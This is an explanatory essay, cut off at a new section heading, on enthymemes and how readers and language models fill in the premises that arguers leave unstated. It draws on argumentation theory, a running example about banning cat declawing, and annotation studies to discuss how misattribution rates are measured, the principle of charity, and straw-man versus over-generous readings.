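# How language models fill in users' unstated premises, and how often they misstate what users believe

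## Unstated premises and what it takes to attribute one

An enthymeme is an argument with at least one premise, or its conclusion, left unstated. Most everyday arguments are enthymemes. A speaker gives a reason for a claim and trusts the listener to see the connection, and the listener usually does, without noticing that anything was missing. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also have to fill in what is missing when a user gives an opinion and a reason for it, and their answer depends on how they interpret what the user left out. A model attributes the unstated part to the user if its answer treats that part as the user's own view, either openly ("since you believe that...") or by proceeding as if it were. This is a misattribution if the user does not hold the view.

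*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) discusses a reader's comment from an online newspaper debate. The commenter claimed that "It should be illegal to declaw your cat" because cats need their claws for defence and instinct. She did not say why a cat's needs should bear on the law. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in his 1958 model of argument, used the term "warrant" for a proposition that links a reason to a claim. One warrant that Habernal and colleagues suggest here is "If cat needs claws for instincts, declawing would be against nature". Another is that most house cats face enemies. A person could easily believe either without the other, and the comment does not show which the commenter had in mind, if either.

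### Why someone has to fill the gap

Aristotle noticed that orators leave out what their hearers can supply. He wrote that to show Doreius has won a contest with a crown for its prize, it is enough to say that he won at the Olympics, since everybody knows that the prize there is a crown. In *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, Hitchcock traces this idea from Aristotle through the Stoics, who defined the enthymeme as an incomplete syllogism, to modern logic textbooks. Hitchcock also sampled real arguments and found that the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of those from scholarly books and 7.7% of those from calls to radio talk shows.

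Writing more would not close every gap either. To argue about declawing, the commenter must take for granted that "cat" means the same thing in both her sentences and that laws can forbid things. Govier (1987), in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, points out that discussion would be impossible without such presumptions, and reserves the term "missing premise" for the much smaller set of propositions that would connect the stated reason to the claim. Even that set can grow quickly. To complete a two-step argument about common sense in Voltaire's time, Govier added five premises and still could not be sure that the conclusion followed. Trying to state every rule of inference also leads to a regress, which Lewis Carroll presented as a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise. If the commenter adds the rule "if cats need their claws, declawing should be illegal", she needs another rule to get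 from the reason and the first rule to the claim, and so on without end.

A model that supplied no unstated premises could hardly answer at all, and one that asked about every premise would be tiresome to use. Someone who wants help with a letter to her councillor about declawing cats does not want to confirm first that cats are animals. Oswald (2016), in *Commitment Attribution and the Reconstruction of Arguments*, observes that people in a conversation fill gaps with little effort because they share a situation, and that they can ask when they are unsure. An analyst working later from a transcript has neither advantage. A chat model often has little information about the user's circumstances, but the user is still there to answer questions. Problems arise when several premises would fill the gap, they call for different replies, and the model uses one that the user does not hold.

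### Four meanings of "the user's premise"

Saying that a user holds a premise can mean at least four things: the user's argument needs it, the user relied on it, the user would accept it if asked, or the user is publicly committed to it.

The philosopher Robert Ennis separated the first two, and Burke (1985) takes up the distinction in *Unstated Premises*. A "needed" assumption is one that makes the argument good, while a "used" assumption is a reason the person actually had, consciously or not. On a strict standard, a good argument is deductively valid, meaning that true premises would guarantee a true conclusion. Neither of the two warrants above makes the cat argument valid, because neither mentions the law. To reach "should be illegal", the argument needs a premise like "the law should forbid any operation that deprives an animal of what it needs for its instincts". That premise would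 arguably also outlaw neutering, which the commenter may well support. Burke notes that infinitely many additions would make any invalid argument valid, so this premise is only one candidate. Ennis and Stephen Norris concluded that no particular unstated assumption is ever logically necessary to an argument. Plumer (1999) disputes this in *Necessary Assumptions* and offers criteria for picking out the assumptions that are necessary.

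Which premise the commenter relied on depends on her history, not on logic. If she wrote because her own cat once fought off a neighbour's dog, then she relied on the premise that house cats face enemies, even though that premise does not make her argument valid. Ennis treats a claim about which assumption someone used as an explanatory hypothesis, and the right hypothesis is the one that best explains why that person said those words in that setting. Burke warns that even if an assumption is plausible, it may not be plausible that the arguer made it, and this applies directly to language models. A reader who picks the most sensible premise has found a useful way to defend the claim but has not yet learned anything about the person who made it.

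People who leave a premise unstated may not always have one in mind. Hitchcock objects that people who reason privately in this incomplete way aren't aware of omitting a premise, and that it would be odd to say they left it out for the benefit of an audience, since they are the audience. In *Psychological Perspectives on the Perception, Appraisal, and Production of Everyday Arguments*, Chittleborough (1999) avoids positing a sentence hidden in the mind by treating an unconscious assumption as a failure to consider the alternative. On this account, the commenter relied on the premise that cats have enemies if it never occurred to her that many cats live safely indoors.

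It is easier to test whether someone accepts a premise than whether she relied on it, but acceptance proves less. If asked, the commenter would probably agree that declawing hurts the cat, but pain was not part of the argument she gave. People can agree on the spot to a proposition they have never considered. They can also reject a premise they did rely on, once they see it written out and think of a counterexample such as indoor cats. An interview can therefore establish fairly well what someone accepts now, but it gives only indirect evidence of what moved her when she wrote.

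A speaker's public commitments are what others may hold her to, whatever she privately thinks. Charles Hamblin's idea of a "commitment store" is a record of what each party to a dialogue has said and conceded. Drawing on this idea, Oswald describes misunderstanding as "commitment misattribution" and warns that an analyst who misreads an arguer risks attacking a straw man, a distorted version of the position that is easier to refute. The commenter's claim, taken as worded, covers a cat whose claws a vet must remove because of a tumour. She is committed to banning that operation until she qualifies her claim, which she would probably do at once if asked.

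Scholars disagree about how far speakers are committed to what they leave unsaid. Govier holds that we are committed to whatever our beliefs entail, but not to everything that would entail them, and a missing premise is usually of the second kind. Grennan (1994), in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?*, similarly holds that anyone who says "P, so C" is committed to "if P then C" but may still reject the generalisation behind it. In Grennan's example, a speaker who knows that about 1% of emeralds are blue says that a stone was an emerald, so it was green. A logician supplies the premise "all emeralds are green", and the speaker denies having meant that. Becker (2012), in *The pragmatics of argumentation*, holds speakers to more, including the implicit premises that make their assertion a reasonable argument. Saying "Dr XY said so", for example, commits the speaker to Dr XY's being an expert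 in the field. Walton (2008), in *The three bases for the enthymeme*, also counts implicit commitments, unlike Hamblin's tradition. On this wider view, a model may fairly tell the commenter that her argument seems to need a principle about animals' instincts and ask whether she accepts it, but even this view gives the model no grounds for telling her that she believes it.

Readers confuse these meanings partly because a good reconstruction, an argument written out with its implicit premises added, is attractive in itself. Govier compares it to a portrait, whose beauty is no evidence that it resembles the sitter. Theorists also disagree about where the added premises come from. Gough and Tindale preferred to call them "hidden", which suggests that they are already in the text for a careful reader to find. Govier once suggested that they exist only in the critic's mind, but later said that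 the gaps are real if the critic has judged correctly what kind of argument it is and how it should work.

### Facts, values, intentions and traits

Suppose the commenter had typed her two sentences into a chat assistant. The assistant might attribute a factual premise to her by replying as if she had said that cats have to defend themselves outdoors. It might attribute a value to her by assuming she ranks an animal's nature above its owner's convenience. It might mistake her intention by offering to draft a petition when she only wanted to know whether her argument was any good. Or it might attribute a personal trait to her by addressing her as a cat owner, though she may never have owned a cat.

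Only the fact and the value could serve as missing premises. Owning a cat and wanting a petition don't connect claws with the law, so it makes no sense to ask whether the argument needs them, though the user can still deny either one. Research on language models covers the four unequally. Work on arguments concentrates on the premise that links reason to claim. *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid* (Ku, Shin and colleagues, 2025), for instance, has several models debate one another to find it. Evidence about intentions, values and traits comes mostly from other research, which need not start from an argument.

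### The misattribution rate

When a model attributes premises to users, the most important figure is the share that those users reject when asked. Measuring it requires author confirmation, which means asking the person who made the argument whether they hold the premise. For the reason Burke gives, a panel's judgment that the premise is reasonable cannot replace that person's answer.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the misattribution rate calculated from the same replies. In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 replies, and 200 of them attribute one premise each to the user. Researchers ask all 200 users, and 50 reject the premise. The misattribution rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. Dividing by all 1,000 replies instead gives 5%. If 40 of the 200 attributions concerned values and users rejected 20 of those, the rate is 50% for values and about 19% for everything else.

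Suppose a second model attributes a premise in only 20 of its 1,000 replies, and users reject 10 of those attributions. It errs in 1% of its replies, compared with 5% for the first model, but half of its attributions are wrong, compared with a quarter of the first model's. A user who wants to know how often she will run into the problem should look at the share of replies. If she has just read "since you believe that..." and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, the share of attributions is the relevant figure.

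Chittleborough made a similar measurement with human readers instead of a model. Ten first-year psychology students wrote arguments on graffiti, child-care fees and the penal system, and other participants read the arguments and listed the assumptions they found. Chittleborough then interviewed five of the writers about each assumption, without revealing that someone else had read their arguments. The writers denied 17 of the 37 assumptions, or 45.9%. With only five writers and three readers, the percentage could easily have been quite different, but the result shows that ordinary readers working from the text alone can often be wrong about what a writer assumed.

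The readers had originally named 68 assumptions. Chittleborough excluded 24 because the writer had stated the point more or less explicitly and 7 because it was unclear whether they were assumptions at all, which left the 37. Including the 24 would almost certainly have lowered the rate, since few people deny what they have just written. A model could improve its score in the same way, by attributing to users only what they had already said. Chittleborough also asked whether the writers had "operated under" each assumption, meaning whether they had relied on it. Some who said no might still have agreed with the proposition, so 45.9% probably overstates how many of the assumptions the writers would have rejected as untrue.

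## Rules for choosing a missing premise: validity, parsimony and charity

Many premises would connect the commenter's reason, that cats need their claws, with her claim that declawing should be illegal. The first four in this table get broader, from one that covers only this argument to one that covers a large part of human life. The fifth is a more cautious version of the second.

| Name | Premise | What else it would ban |
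|---|---|---|
| Bare conditional | If cats need their claws for defence and instinct, it should be illegal to declaw your cat. | Nothing |
| Cat rule | The law should forbid any operation that deprives a cat of something it needs for defence and instinct. | Pulling a cat's teeth, even rotten ones |
| Animal rule | The law should forbid any operation that deprives an animal of something it needs for its instincts. | Cutting a duck's wing so that it cannot fly and, arguably, neutering pets |
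| Nature rule | The law should forbid whatever goes against nature. | Arguably vaccines, spectacles and central heating |
| Qualified rule | The law should forbid any operation that deprives a cat of something it needs, unless there is a good enough reason for it. | Pulling a cat's healthy teeth for the owner's convenience |

The claim follows from the reason and any premise on the ladder, though the higher premises need others added. Anyone who accepts the reason and the bare conditional must accept the claim. The cat rule gives the same result once we add that declawing removes a cat's claws. The animal rule also needs the premise that cats are animals. The nature rule needs the further premise that depriving an animal of what it needs for its instincts goes against nature.

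With those additions, anyone who accepts the nature rule must also accept the animal rule, and so on down to the bare conditional, so a more general premise commits the commenter to more claims. The reverse does not hold, since someone who has had her dog neutered can accept the cat rule and reject the animal rule without contradicting herself.

### What each rule selects

Some logicians hold that every good argument is deductively valid, so an incomplete argument needs enough added premises to make its conclusion follow with certainty. Stephen Thomas's textbook *Practical Reasoning in Natural Language* teaches students to do this before asking whether the premises are true. All four steps of the ladder make the argument valid, so validity is no reason to prefer one over another. Thomas accepts that an argument can be completed in many ways, and calls it unsound only if every possible completion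 contains a falsehood. The possible completions are endless, so Thomas settles for checking every "reasonable" attempt. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, Govier objects that this policy also makes it impossible to fault an argument's reasoning, because every fallacy becomes a valid argument with a false premise.

Govier's example is an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote in 1970 that it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, and that the limit could therefore be lowered until it controlled the population. A bare conditional would make this valid, but it only repeats Hardin's inference. A critic could instead supply the premise that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one. This premise gives the critic something new to examine because it goes beyond what Hardin wrote. Govier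 doubts that it is fair to attribute to Hardin a premise so much easier to attack than his own inference. The animal rule raises the same difficulty. Because it goes beyond what the commenter wrote, it is more interesting to discuss than the bare conditional, but it is also less certain that the commenter holds it.

The second rule is parsimony. *Implicit Premises*, a section of W. W. Norton's textbook *The Art of Reasoning*, tells students to pick a premise that narrows the gap in an argument without committing the speaker to more than necessary. If someone infers from some classmates' failing French that they do not enjoy it, the textbook supplies the premise "Students never enjoy subjects in which they are failing" rather than the broader claim that people never enjoy anything they find difficult.

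On the ladder, this rule picks the bare conditional, which is useless. *No More Charity, Please!* (Paglieri, 2007) discusses Hitchcock's example of this problem. Someone says that all monkeys are primates, so all monkeys are mammals. Almost everyone would supply the premise "all primates are mammals". The premise "either not all monkeys are primates or all monkeys are mammals" would also make the argument valid, and it is weaker because the natural premise entails it but not the reverse. Yet no ordinary listener would think of it. The equivalent for the cat example is "either cats don't need their claws or declawing should be illegal", which is the bare conditional in a different form. Hitchcock concludes that people supply a general rule that would license the inference, not the weakest premise that would complete it.

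Govier excludes the bare conditional from the missing premises, which leaves the cat rule as the weakest candidate. An interpreter who attributes the cat rule rather than the animal rule will be wrong less often about what the author accepts, because anyone who consistently holds the animal rule also accepts the cat rule, while many people accept only the cat rule. Even so, the author may not have relied on it. If an animal rights campaigner wrote the comment, she was thinking of all animals, and the cat rule leaves out most of what she cares about.

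The Norton textbook sometimes prefers a premise that supports the conclusion without guaranteeing it. If someone predicts rain because a cold front is coming, "cold fronts usually bring rain" is true and gives fairly strong support, while "cold fronts always bring rain" would make the argument valid but is false. For an argument that the government should restrict handguns because this would reduce crime, the textbook rejects the premise that the government should do everything possible to reduce crime, since that would justify troops on every street corner. It instead supplies the premises that the government should take measures that reduce crime without unduly sacrificing other values, and that restricting handguns would not unduly sacrifice them. The qualified rule in the table follows this model and also needs a second premise, that owners who have their cats declawed do not have a good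 enough reason. The pair is easier to defend than the cat rule, but it attributes two opinions to the commenter instead of one, and owners who declaw their cats to protect furniture would dispute the second.

A third rule is to choose the premise that the arguer would find plausible. Govier says the interpreter should choose, among the premises that fill the gap, those that fit the arguer's other beliefs, intentions and commitments. A mention of the commenter's own neutered dog would eliminate the animal rule, while an objection to docking puppies' tails would make it the leading candidate. Her two sentences about cats contain no such evidence, so an interpreter who applies this third rule to them will probably rely on their own sense of what is plausible. Govier adds that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know whether declawing should be legal does best with the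 most defensible premise, but someone who wants to know how the commenter reasoned may need a different one.

The last of the four rules is to look for a familiar pattern of argument. Douglas Walton and Chris Reed proposed using a catalogue of "argumentation schemes", recurring patterns such as the appeal to expert opinion, to work out what is missing. If the comment applies a general rule to a case, the missing premise is that rule, and any of the top three steps on the ladder would serve. If it is an argument from consequences, the missing premise is that declawed cats come to harm and that the law should prevent such harm, which is not on the ladder. The pattern shows what sort of premise to look for, but not how general it should be.

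Patterns of argument can also show that no premise is missing. Suppose the commenter had written that nobody may cut off a child's fingertips, so nobody should declaw a cat. Gough and Tindale discuss a similar analogy between failed brakes and a failed mind, and add the premise that the two situations are comparable. Govier replies that comparing cases is how an analogy works. Adding the comparison as a premise turns a method of reasoning into a premise, and every argument would then need its method added too.

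The four rules can conflict, and interpreters who apply them carefully can still disagree. Brun and Rott (2013) conclude that reconstructing an enthymeme typically gives no unique result. Interpreters may even disagree about whether to add anything. In *An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding*, a paper on formal methods, Ben-Naim, David and Hunter (2025) propose removing irrelevant premises as well as supplying missing ones.

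### Gap-fillers and back-ups

Robert Ennis distinguished two kinds of unstated premise. A gap-filler, such as the cat rule, combines with the stated reason to support the claim. A back-up supports something already in the argument. If the commenter believes that cats need their claws because she has watched one climb a tree to escape a dog, that observation is a back-up for her stated reason. She would cite it if a reader doubted that cats need their claws, but it would not explain what cats' needs have to do with the law.

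Grennan argues that rules like the cat rule are back-ups too. The commenter is already committed to the bare conditional, and the cat rule supports that conditional. The rule does not support the claim about declawing by itself, since it leaves open whether cats need their claws. Nobody thinks an argument is incomplete when the speaker leaves out the evidence for her stated reason, so Grennan says that leaving out the evidence for her conditional does not make it incomplete either. If every back-up counted as part of the argument, each would need a back-up of its own and the argument would never end.

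This would explain Hitchcock's observation that people don't realize they have left out a premise. They state a back-up only when challenged, and nobody had yet given the commenter a reason to choose between the cat rule and the animal rule.

Govier keeps the term "missing premise" but sets demanding conditions for using it. Before saying that the cat rule is missing from the comment, an interpreter has to decide that the comment is an argument, and what type of argument it is. The interpreter must then judge that it fails by the standards of that type, that the cat rule would repair it, and that it is incomplete and not simply bad. The interpreter chooses between the cat rule and its rivals only after making these judgments. Any of them can be wrong, and Govier distrusts anyone who confidently says that an argument "clearly" has a certain missing premise. The decision between an incomplete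 argument and a bad one is especially easy to skip. The commenter may have moved from "this is bad for cats" to "this should be illegal" without any view about what laws are for.

### Two principles of charity

When several readings are possible, interpreters often appeal to the principle of charity, the rule that they should prefer a reading that makes the speaker reasonable or the argument strong. Philosophers have used it both to understand a whole language and to analyse a single argument.

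Govier (1987), in *A New Approach to Charity*, traces the first use of the principle of charity to Neil Wilson, who suggested in 1959 that an interpreter unsure what a name refers to should pick whatever makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the idea to a translator among people whose language no outsider knows. Quine thought that if the translation has them saying something startlingly false, a mistake in the translation is a more likely explanation than silliness in the speakers.

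Donald Davidson held that we cannot understand anyone without interpreting them charitably. Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), explains the reasoning with Davidson's example of Kurt, who says "Es regnet". We need to know what Kurt believes about the weather to work out what his sentence means, but we need to understand his words to learn what he believes. Davidson therefore assumes that Kurt is usually right about whether it is raining near him. If Kurt agrees with the sentence when it is raining and not otherwise, the sentence probably means that it is raining. We can revise the assumption later with more evidence.

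The second kind of charity applies once the interpreter has understood the words. In his 1976 textbook *Reasoning*, Michael Scriven asks critics to interpret an argument in the best possible way, even if that means rewording it slightly. He considers this fair, and also prudent, because an author whose careless wording is attacked can easily change it to meet the objection. Thomas's method of adding premises until an argument is valid is also charity of this kind, as is the work of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who treat an argument as a move in a discussion aimed at resolving a disagreement. Snoeck Henkemans, writing in their tradition, says that the charitable reading is the one the arguer is most likely to defend successfully.

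These principles maximise different things. Wilson, Quine and Davidson maximise agreement with what the interpreter takes to be true. Daniel Dennett, who predicts the behaviour of people and chess computers by assigning them beliefs and goals, maximises rationality. Scriven and the argumentation theorists maximise the strength of an argument. Davidson's principle helps establish that "cat" in the comment means cats, but it does not help in choosing between the cat rule and the animal rule, because a reader who picks the wrong one has still understood every word. Lewiński adds that charity about language involves attributing beliefs, while argumentation theorists mostly attribute public commitments, which they can check against what the arguer said.

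Even "the strongest reading" can mean different things. In Lewiński's example, someone won't date a man because "mathematicians are so boring". Jonathan Adler proposed that the strongest reading is the most extreme one, "all mathematicians are boring", because it allows the most severe test. On the other view, the strongest reading is the one that is easiest to defend, "some mathematicians are boring". But a premise that is easy to defend can make the argument worse, so a charitable interpreter has to decide whether to protect the premise or the whole argument. If the commenter meant only that some cats need their claws, nobody could disagree with that, but she would have given hardly any reason to forbid declawing the rest.

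### Objections to charity, and the replies

One objection is that charity credits people with better arguments than they made. A charitable interpreter supplies a premise that makes the argument succeed, but if the author did not hold that premise, the argument is now partly the interpreter's. Ralph Johnson complained that under Scriven's policy the author provides a skeleton and the critic provides the flesh.

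Adler answers that it need not matter whose argument it is. Govier's summary of this position in *On Adler On Charity* is that charity serves to find out whether the conclusion is correct. This is a good answer for someone deciding how to vote on a declawing ban, but Govier replies that such a person doesn't particularly need the comment and could think about declawing directly. She accepts a moderate charity, which is used only to choose between readings that the text supports equally well and never to override the text. Johnson restricts the principle further, to fully expressed arguments by serious people on serious matters, which excludes enthymemes.

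*Expanded Notes on Charity*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Idaho, gives the more practical defence that a charitable critic is more likely to state the argument in a form its author approves, so the discussion can move on. But the author's approval is weak evidence of what the original argument was. Lewiński imagines an arguer whose vague statement is under attack. When a bystander offers a better version, she replies that this is what she was trying to say, but she had not managed to put it so elegantly. She may be remembering her original thought or adopting a new one, and she may not be able to tell which.

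A second objection is that charity imposes the interpreter's own view of what is reasonable, because choosing the most sensible reading requires a standard of good sense, and in practice interpreters use their own. An interpreter who thinks neutering is responsible ownership will find the animal rule absurd and, out of charity, not attribute it to the commenter. One who opposes all surgery on healthy animals will find it the most sensible of the five and, for the same reason, attribute it to her. Govier warns that when we are too charitable, we look for other people's views and find only our own.

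In reply, Davidson accepts that we start from our own standards but denies that this eliminates disagreement. We can recognise that someone disagrees with us about declawing only if we agree with her about most things, such as what cats and claws are. His method also lets us attribute mistakes to people when we can explain them. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett still thought the principle of charity too strong, and sorted its possible versions into five grades, starting with the mildest. Under the first, we should not assume in advance that people are irrational. Under the second, we should not specially favour that interpretation. Under the third, we should not call people irrational without an empirically supported account of what they are doing when they break the rules of reasoning. The fourth requires overwhelming evidence, and the fifth forbids the judgment altogether. Thagard and Nisbett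 rejected the last two. Hegel, for example, wrote that a moving thing is both here and not here at the same moment, and a translator who removed the contradiction to make him sensible would not be taking him seriously. Govier shares their view and adds that we can understand a people's belief that swamp light is a spirit without thinking there is any truth in it.

Pruś and Sikora (2023), in *The Dialectical Principle of Charity*, also find serious problems with Davidson's version, and propose modifying the principle along the lines of a rule by Ignatius Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits. Loyola told his readers to be more ready to interpret a neighbour's statement favourably than to condemn it, and to ask how the neighbour meant it if they could not find a favourable interpretation. Asking the neighbour answers the objection better than any refinement of the interpreter's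 standards, at least when the neighbour is available.

Lewiński raises a third objection, that charity to one side can be unfair to the other. Suppose the commenter's neighbour replies that a ban on declawing would mean a ban on neutering too. If an analyst charitably supplies the cat rule as the commenter's premise, the neighbour has attacked something the commenter never said, but if the analyst supplies the animal rule, the neighbour has found a real difficulty. The principle of charity applies to both arguers, and a reading that helps one hurts the other. The analyst therefore cannot have a duty to be charitable to both, since that is impossible.

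Lewiński's solution is to drop the assumption that charity is always due to the person making the argument. The analyst should first look for a clear reading, and then for one that both sides accept. If the parties are unavailable, the analyst can look for a reading that is charitable to both. If doubt remains, the benefit of the doubt goes to the person making the argument in a constructive setting, such as a classroom, and to the person objecting in a critical one, such as a criminal trial or a peer review. A judge should therefore not fill gaps in a prosecutor's case. When a user asks a chat model to help improve her comment, the setting is constructive. If she pastes in the whole exchange and asks who won, charity towards her becomes a form of bias. Lewiński's procedure gives less guidance for the many real exchanges that fall between constructive and critical settings.

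### Familiarity instead of charity

Fabio Paglieri and John Woods (2010) argue in *Enthymemes* that listeners understand an enthymeme without repairing it. They think this debate starts from the mistaken assumption that a listener receives a defective argument and has to repair it first. They compare an enthymeme to a sentence with a few letters missing, such as "Sarah was giv– Harry the kiss of life". The damaged sentence expresses the same statement as the intact one, and we don't call it false if that statement is true. In the same way, "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal" already expresses the full argument, including the premise that all men are mortal, and anyone who knows the language hears it that way.

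They use parsimony, the tendency to save effort, to explain why listeners settle on one full argument when several would fit the words. The listener takes the completion that comes to mind most readily, which depends on two kinds of familiarity. A premise has "semantic familiarity" if the listener already believes it, and an argument's form has "inferential familiarity" if the listener often reasons that way. For example, listeners told that all butterflies are short-lived, so *Psittacula krameri* is short-lived, conclude that the speaker takes *Psittacula krameri* to be a butterfly. They have probably never heard of it, and it is in fact a parrot, but they know the pattern of applying a general statement to a member of a group.

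Paglieri and Woods turn this into a two-step procedure. In the first step, the listener rules out completions that rely on a "notoriously false" premise, one that the listener believes is false and believes every sane speaker of the language knows is false. From the rest, the listener chooses the completion with the most familiar shape. If two shapes are equally familiar, the listener prefers a premise they believe to one they don't. The second step applies only if every completion relies on a notoriously false premise, and the listener then chooses the most familiar shape, however crazy the result. For example, the only way to understand "I am happy, so Mars is not a planet" is to credit the speaker with the absurd premise that if they are happy, Mars is not a planet.

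Their examples show that listeners would rather think a speaker misinformed than illogical, and illogical rather than insane. If someone says that the fruit fly is short-lived, so it is a butterfly, listeners supply the premise that all short-lived animals are butterflies. That premise is false, but the true premise that all butterflies are short-lived would make the reasoning invalid. If someone says that every Catholic priest is male, so John is a Catholic priest, listeners supply "John is male" and accept that the reasoning is bad. A valid version would need the premise that if every Catholic priest is male then John is a Catholic priest, which no sane person believes.

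The cat argument shows a weakness in this procedure. Many listeners would reject the nature rule as notoriously false, since hardly anyone wants to outlaw vaccines. The cat rule and the animal rule remain, and both apply a general rule to a case, a familiar form of argument. Paglieri and Woods call such ties unlikely, but any series of increasingly general premises with the same form will produce one. The tie-breaker then selects whichever rule the listener believes. A listener who accepts the cat rule and rejects the animal rule will attribute the cat rule to the commenter, whatever the commenter had in mind.

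Their claim that enthymemes are unambiguous also applies to fewer arguments than it seems to, because they define an enthymeme narrowly, as an argument whose full version is plain to anyone who understands the words. "It is raining, so Eveline won't be driving to Calgary" falls outside the definition, because the listener has to know that Eveline is afraid of driving in the rain. They call arguments that are hard to understand "recalcitrant" and agree that these need reconstruction. The comment about cats probably falls outside the definition too, since a reader can know English without knowing which rule connects claws to the law. Their account explains well why people easily understand "Socrates is a man, so he is mortal", but it doesn't establish how many everyday arguments are like it.

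Parsimony also applies to what speakers remember. Paglieri describes someone who says that the climate is changing for the worse because we are polluting the environment. The speaker is confident of the connection and remembers having once considered it carefully, but can no longer reconstruct the reasons. Paglieri thinks keeping the conclusion without the reasons is a rational way to use a limited memory. So even an honest speaker may be unable to give the reasoning behind a premise when an interpreter asks for it.

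In *Enthymematic parsimony* (2011), Paglieri and Woods hold that some versions of charity are compatible with parsimony, but that saving effort is the more basic explanation. The difference matters because an interpreter can defend a charitable reading as fair to the author, whereas a familiar reading is only the one that came to mind first. Paglieri presents the theory as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and suggests some tests. For instance, "Jesus did not die, therefore he was not a man" should take longer to understand than the argument about Socrates, because its pattern is less familiar.

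### When backgrounds differ

Interpreters who rely on what is familiar to them will understand people like themselves best. Paglieri points out that what is familiar to the interpreter may not be familiar to the arguer, and that parsimony does not guarantee that the two arrive at the same argument. They usually do when they share a culture and similar experiences. A reader who grew up on a farm, where cats live outdoors and fight, may find it obvious that the comment's missing premise is about self-defence. Someone from a city flat may think first of cruelty and find that premise just as obvious.

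In Paglieri's account, the speaker counts an exchange as successful if the listener does not dismiss the argument as nonsense, and the listener counts it as successful if they arrive at a sensible argument. Both conditions can hold when the listener has understood a different argument from the one the speaker had in mind, and neither needs to notice the difference. Both are then encouraged to go on leaving things out and filling them in as before.

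Something similar could happen with a language model, although Paglieri and Woods write only about people. The premise a model supplies most readily would presumably reflect the text and feedback its developers trained it on. If so, it would suit users whose assumptions are common in that material and misrepresent other users more often. A premise that a model or a person supplies easily is evidence about the interpreter's background as well as the author's.

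### The straw man and the over-generous reading

The neighbour could set up a straw man, a distorted version of the commenter's argument that is easier to attack, by telling her that she wants to outlaw everything unnatural and then asking why she objects to spectacles. In an example from Paglieri, John takes the better of two apples and Nancy reproaches him. He asks which one she would have chosen, and she says the worse one. He replies that she should be satisfied, since that is the one she got. Nancy meant that she would have taken the worse apple out of politeness, but John responds as if she preferred it.

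An over-generous reading is the opposite mistake. Walton describes it as a reverse straw man, in which the interpreter makes a bad argument look good by getting the arguer's position wrong. Suppose the commenter wants to ban declawing without exception, even for a cat with a tumour in its paw. A reader who credits her with the qualified rule has given her a more sensible opinion than the one she holds. Some people now use "steelmanning" to mean deliberately answering the best version of an opponent's view. Govier notes the complaint that this can be arrogant, because the interpreter presumes to know the opponent's best argument better than the opponent does.

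The two errors call for different precautions because authors react to them differently. Authors often correct a straw man because it makes them look foolish. They have less reason to object to a version of their argument that makes them look wise, and may even adopt it. An interpreter who worries only about being unfair will therefore tend to become more generous and hear few complaints.

Which error an interpreter has made depends on what the author believes, not just on the premise. Attributing the animal rule to someone who cares only about cats gives her an opinion that is easy to attack. Attributing the cat rule to a campaigner who wants all such operations banned is too generous, because that rule is easier to defend than her own view. She might well object to it because it leaves out every other animal.

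## How human readers fill the gap, and how far they agree

In *Fill the Gap! Analyzing Implicit Premises between Claims from Online Debates*, Boltužić and Šnajder (2016) hired three annotators to write the missing premises for 500 arguments from an online debating site, 125 each on marijuana, gay rights, abortion and Barack Obama. They gave the annotators no rule for completing the arguments. Each argument paired a sentence from a user's post with a "main claim", which earlier annotators had picked from a fixed list for that topic. For example, one user wrote that marijuana is not taxed and that the people who sell it "are usually criminals of some sort". The earlier annotators matched this to "Legalized marijuana can be controlled and regulated by the government". One completion used three premises: criminals sell whatever is not taxed, someone should stop criminals from selling things,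 and the government controls and regulates whatever it taxes.

The annotators could also answer that the two claims did not match, or that they meant the same thing and needed no premise.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises per gap | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Words per gap | 26.7 | 23.7 | 18.6 |
| Pairs judged not to match | 1.2% | 3.6% | 14.5% |

On average, the annotators' premises for the same gap overlapped in about 32% of their words. This figure understates their agreement, because two people can put the same premise in different words. But differences in wording don't explain why Annotator 3 refused to connect one pair in seven while Annotator 1 refused about one in eighty. The number of premises an annotator wrote seems to have depended mostly on the annotator. The topic made little difference, with an average of 2.5 premises for abortion and 2.8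 for each of the others. The size of the gap also mattered only slightly. Boltužić and Šnajder asked crowd workers how similar the paired claims on marijuana were, and the correlation between similarity and the number of premises was only −0.22.

In one post on marijuana, a user predicted "loads of empathy and joy for about 6 hours", followed by "irrational, stimulant-induced paranoia" that would surely bring about a third world war. The main claim was that legalising marijuana causes crime. Annotator 1 connected the prediction to this claim with six premises, including that marijuana is a stimulant, that paranoia causes war and that aggression is a crime. Annotator 3 used only one, that marijuana leads to paranoia, which can lead to crime. But the user's sentence doesn't name the drug, and the description fits ecstasy much better than marijuana. The user was probably mocking someone's suggestion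 that ecstasy would bring world peace. If so, both annotators attributed to the user an opinion about the wrong drug because the main claim was about marijuana.

An annotator who reasons well can still supply a wrong premise if the conclusion they are given is wrong. Another user complained that Obama supported the Bush tax cuts and had not tried to end them. The earlier annotators had matched this to "Obama destroyed our economy", so the missing premise became "The Bush tax cuts destroyed our economy". A user who only meant that Obama had broken a promise would reject both statements. Boltužić and Šnajder acknowledge that they cannot analyse the genuine implicit premises of a claim's author, who might have chosen a different main claim and different premises.

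The two researchers also sorted 50 of the marijuana premises by type. About 85% stated facts, 9% values and 6% policies. With so few premises from one topic, the share of values could easily be different elsewhere. The main marijuana claims they quote are factual, and getting from one factual claim to another does not usually require a value. The researchers also often disagreed about the type, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

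They classed 62% of the premises as ones that almost anyone would accept, and 38% as specific to people who support the claim. An annotator who attributes a premise from the first group to a user is very unlikely to be wrong, but attributing one from the second group means guessing that the user thinks as other supporters do.

### Finding a warrant by arguing the opposite

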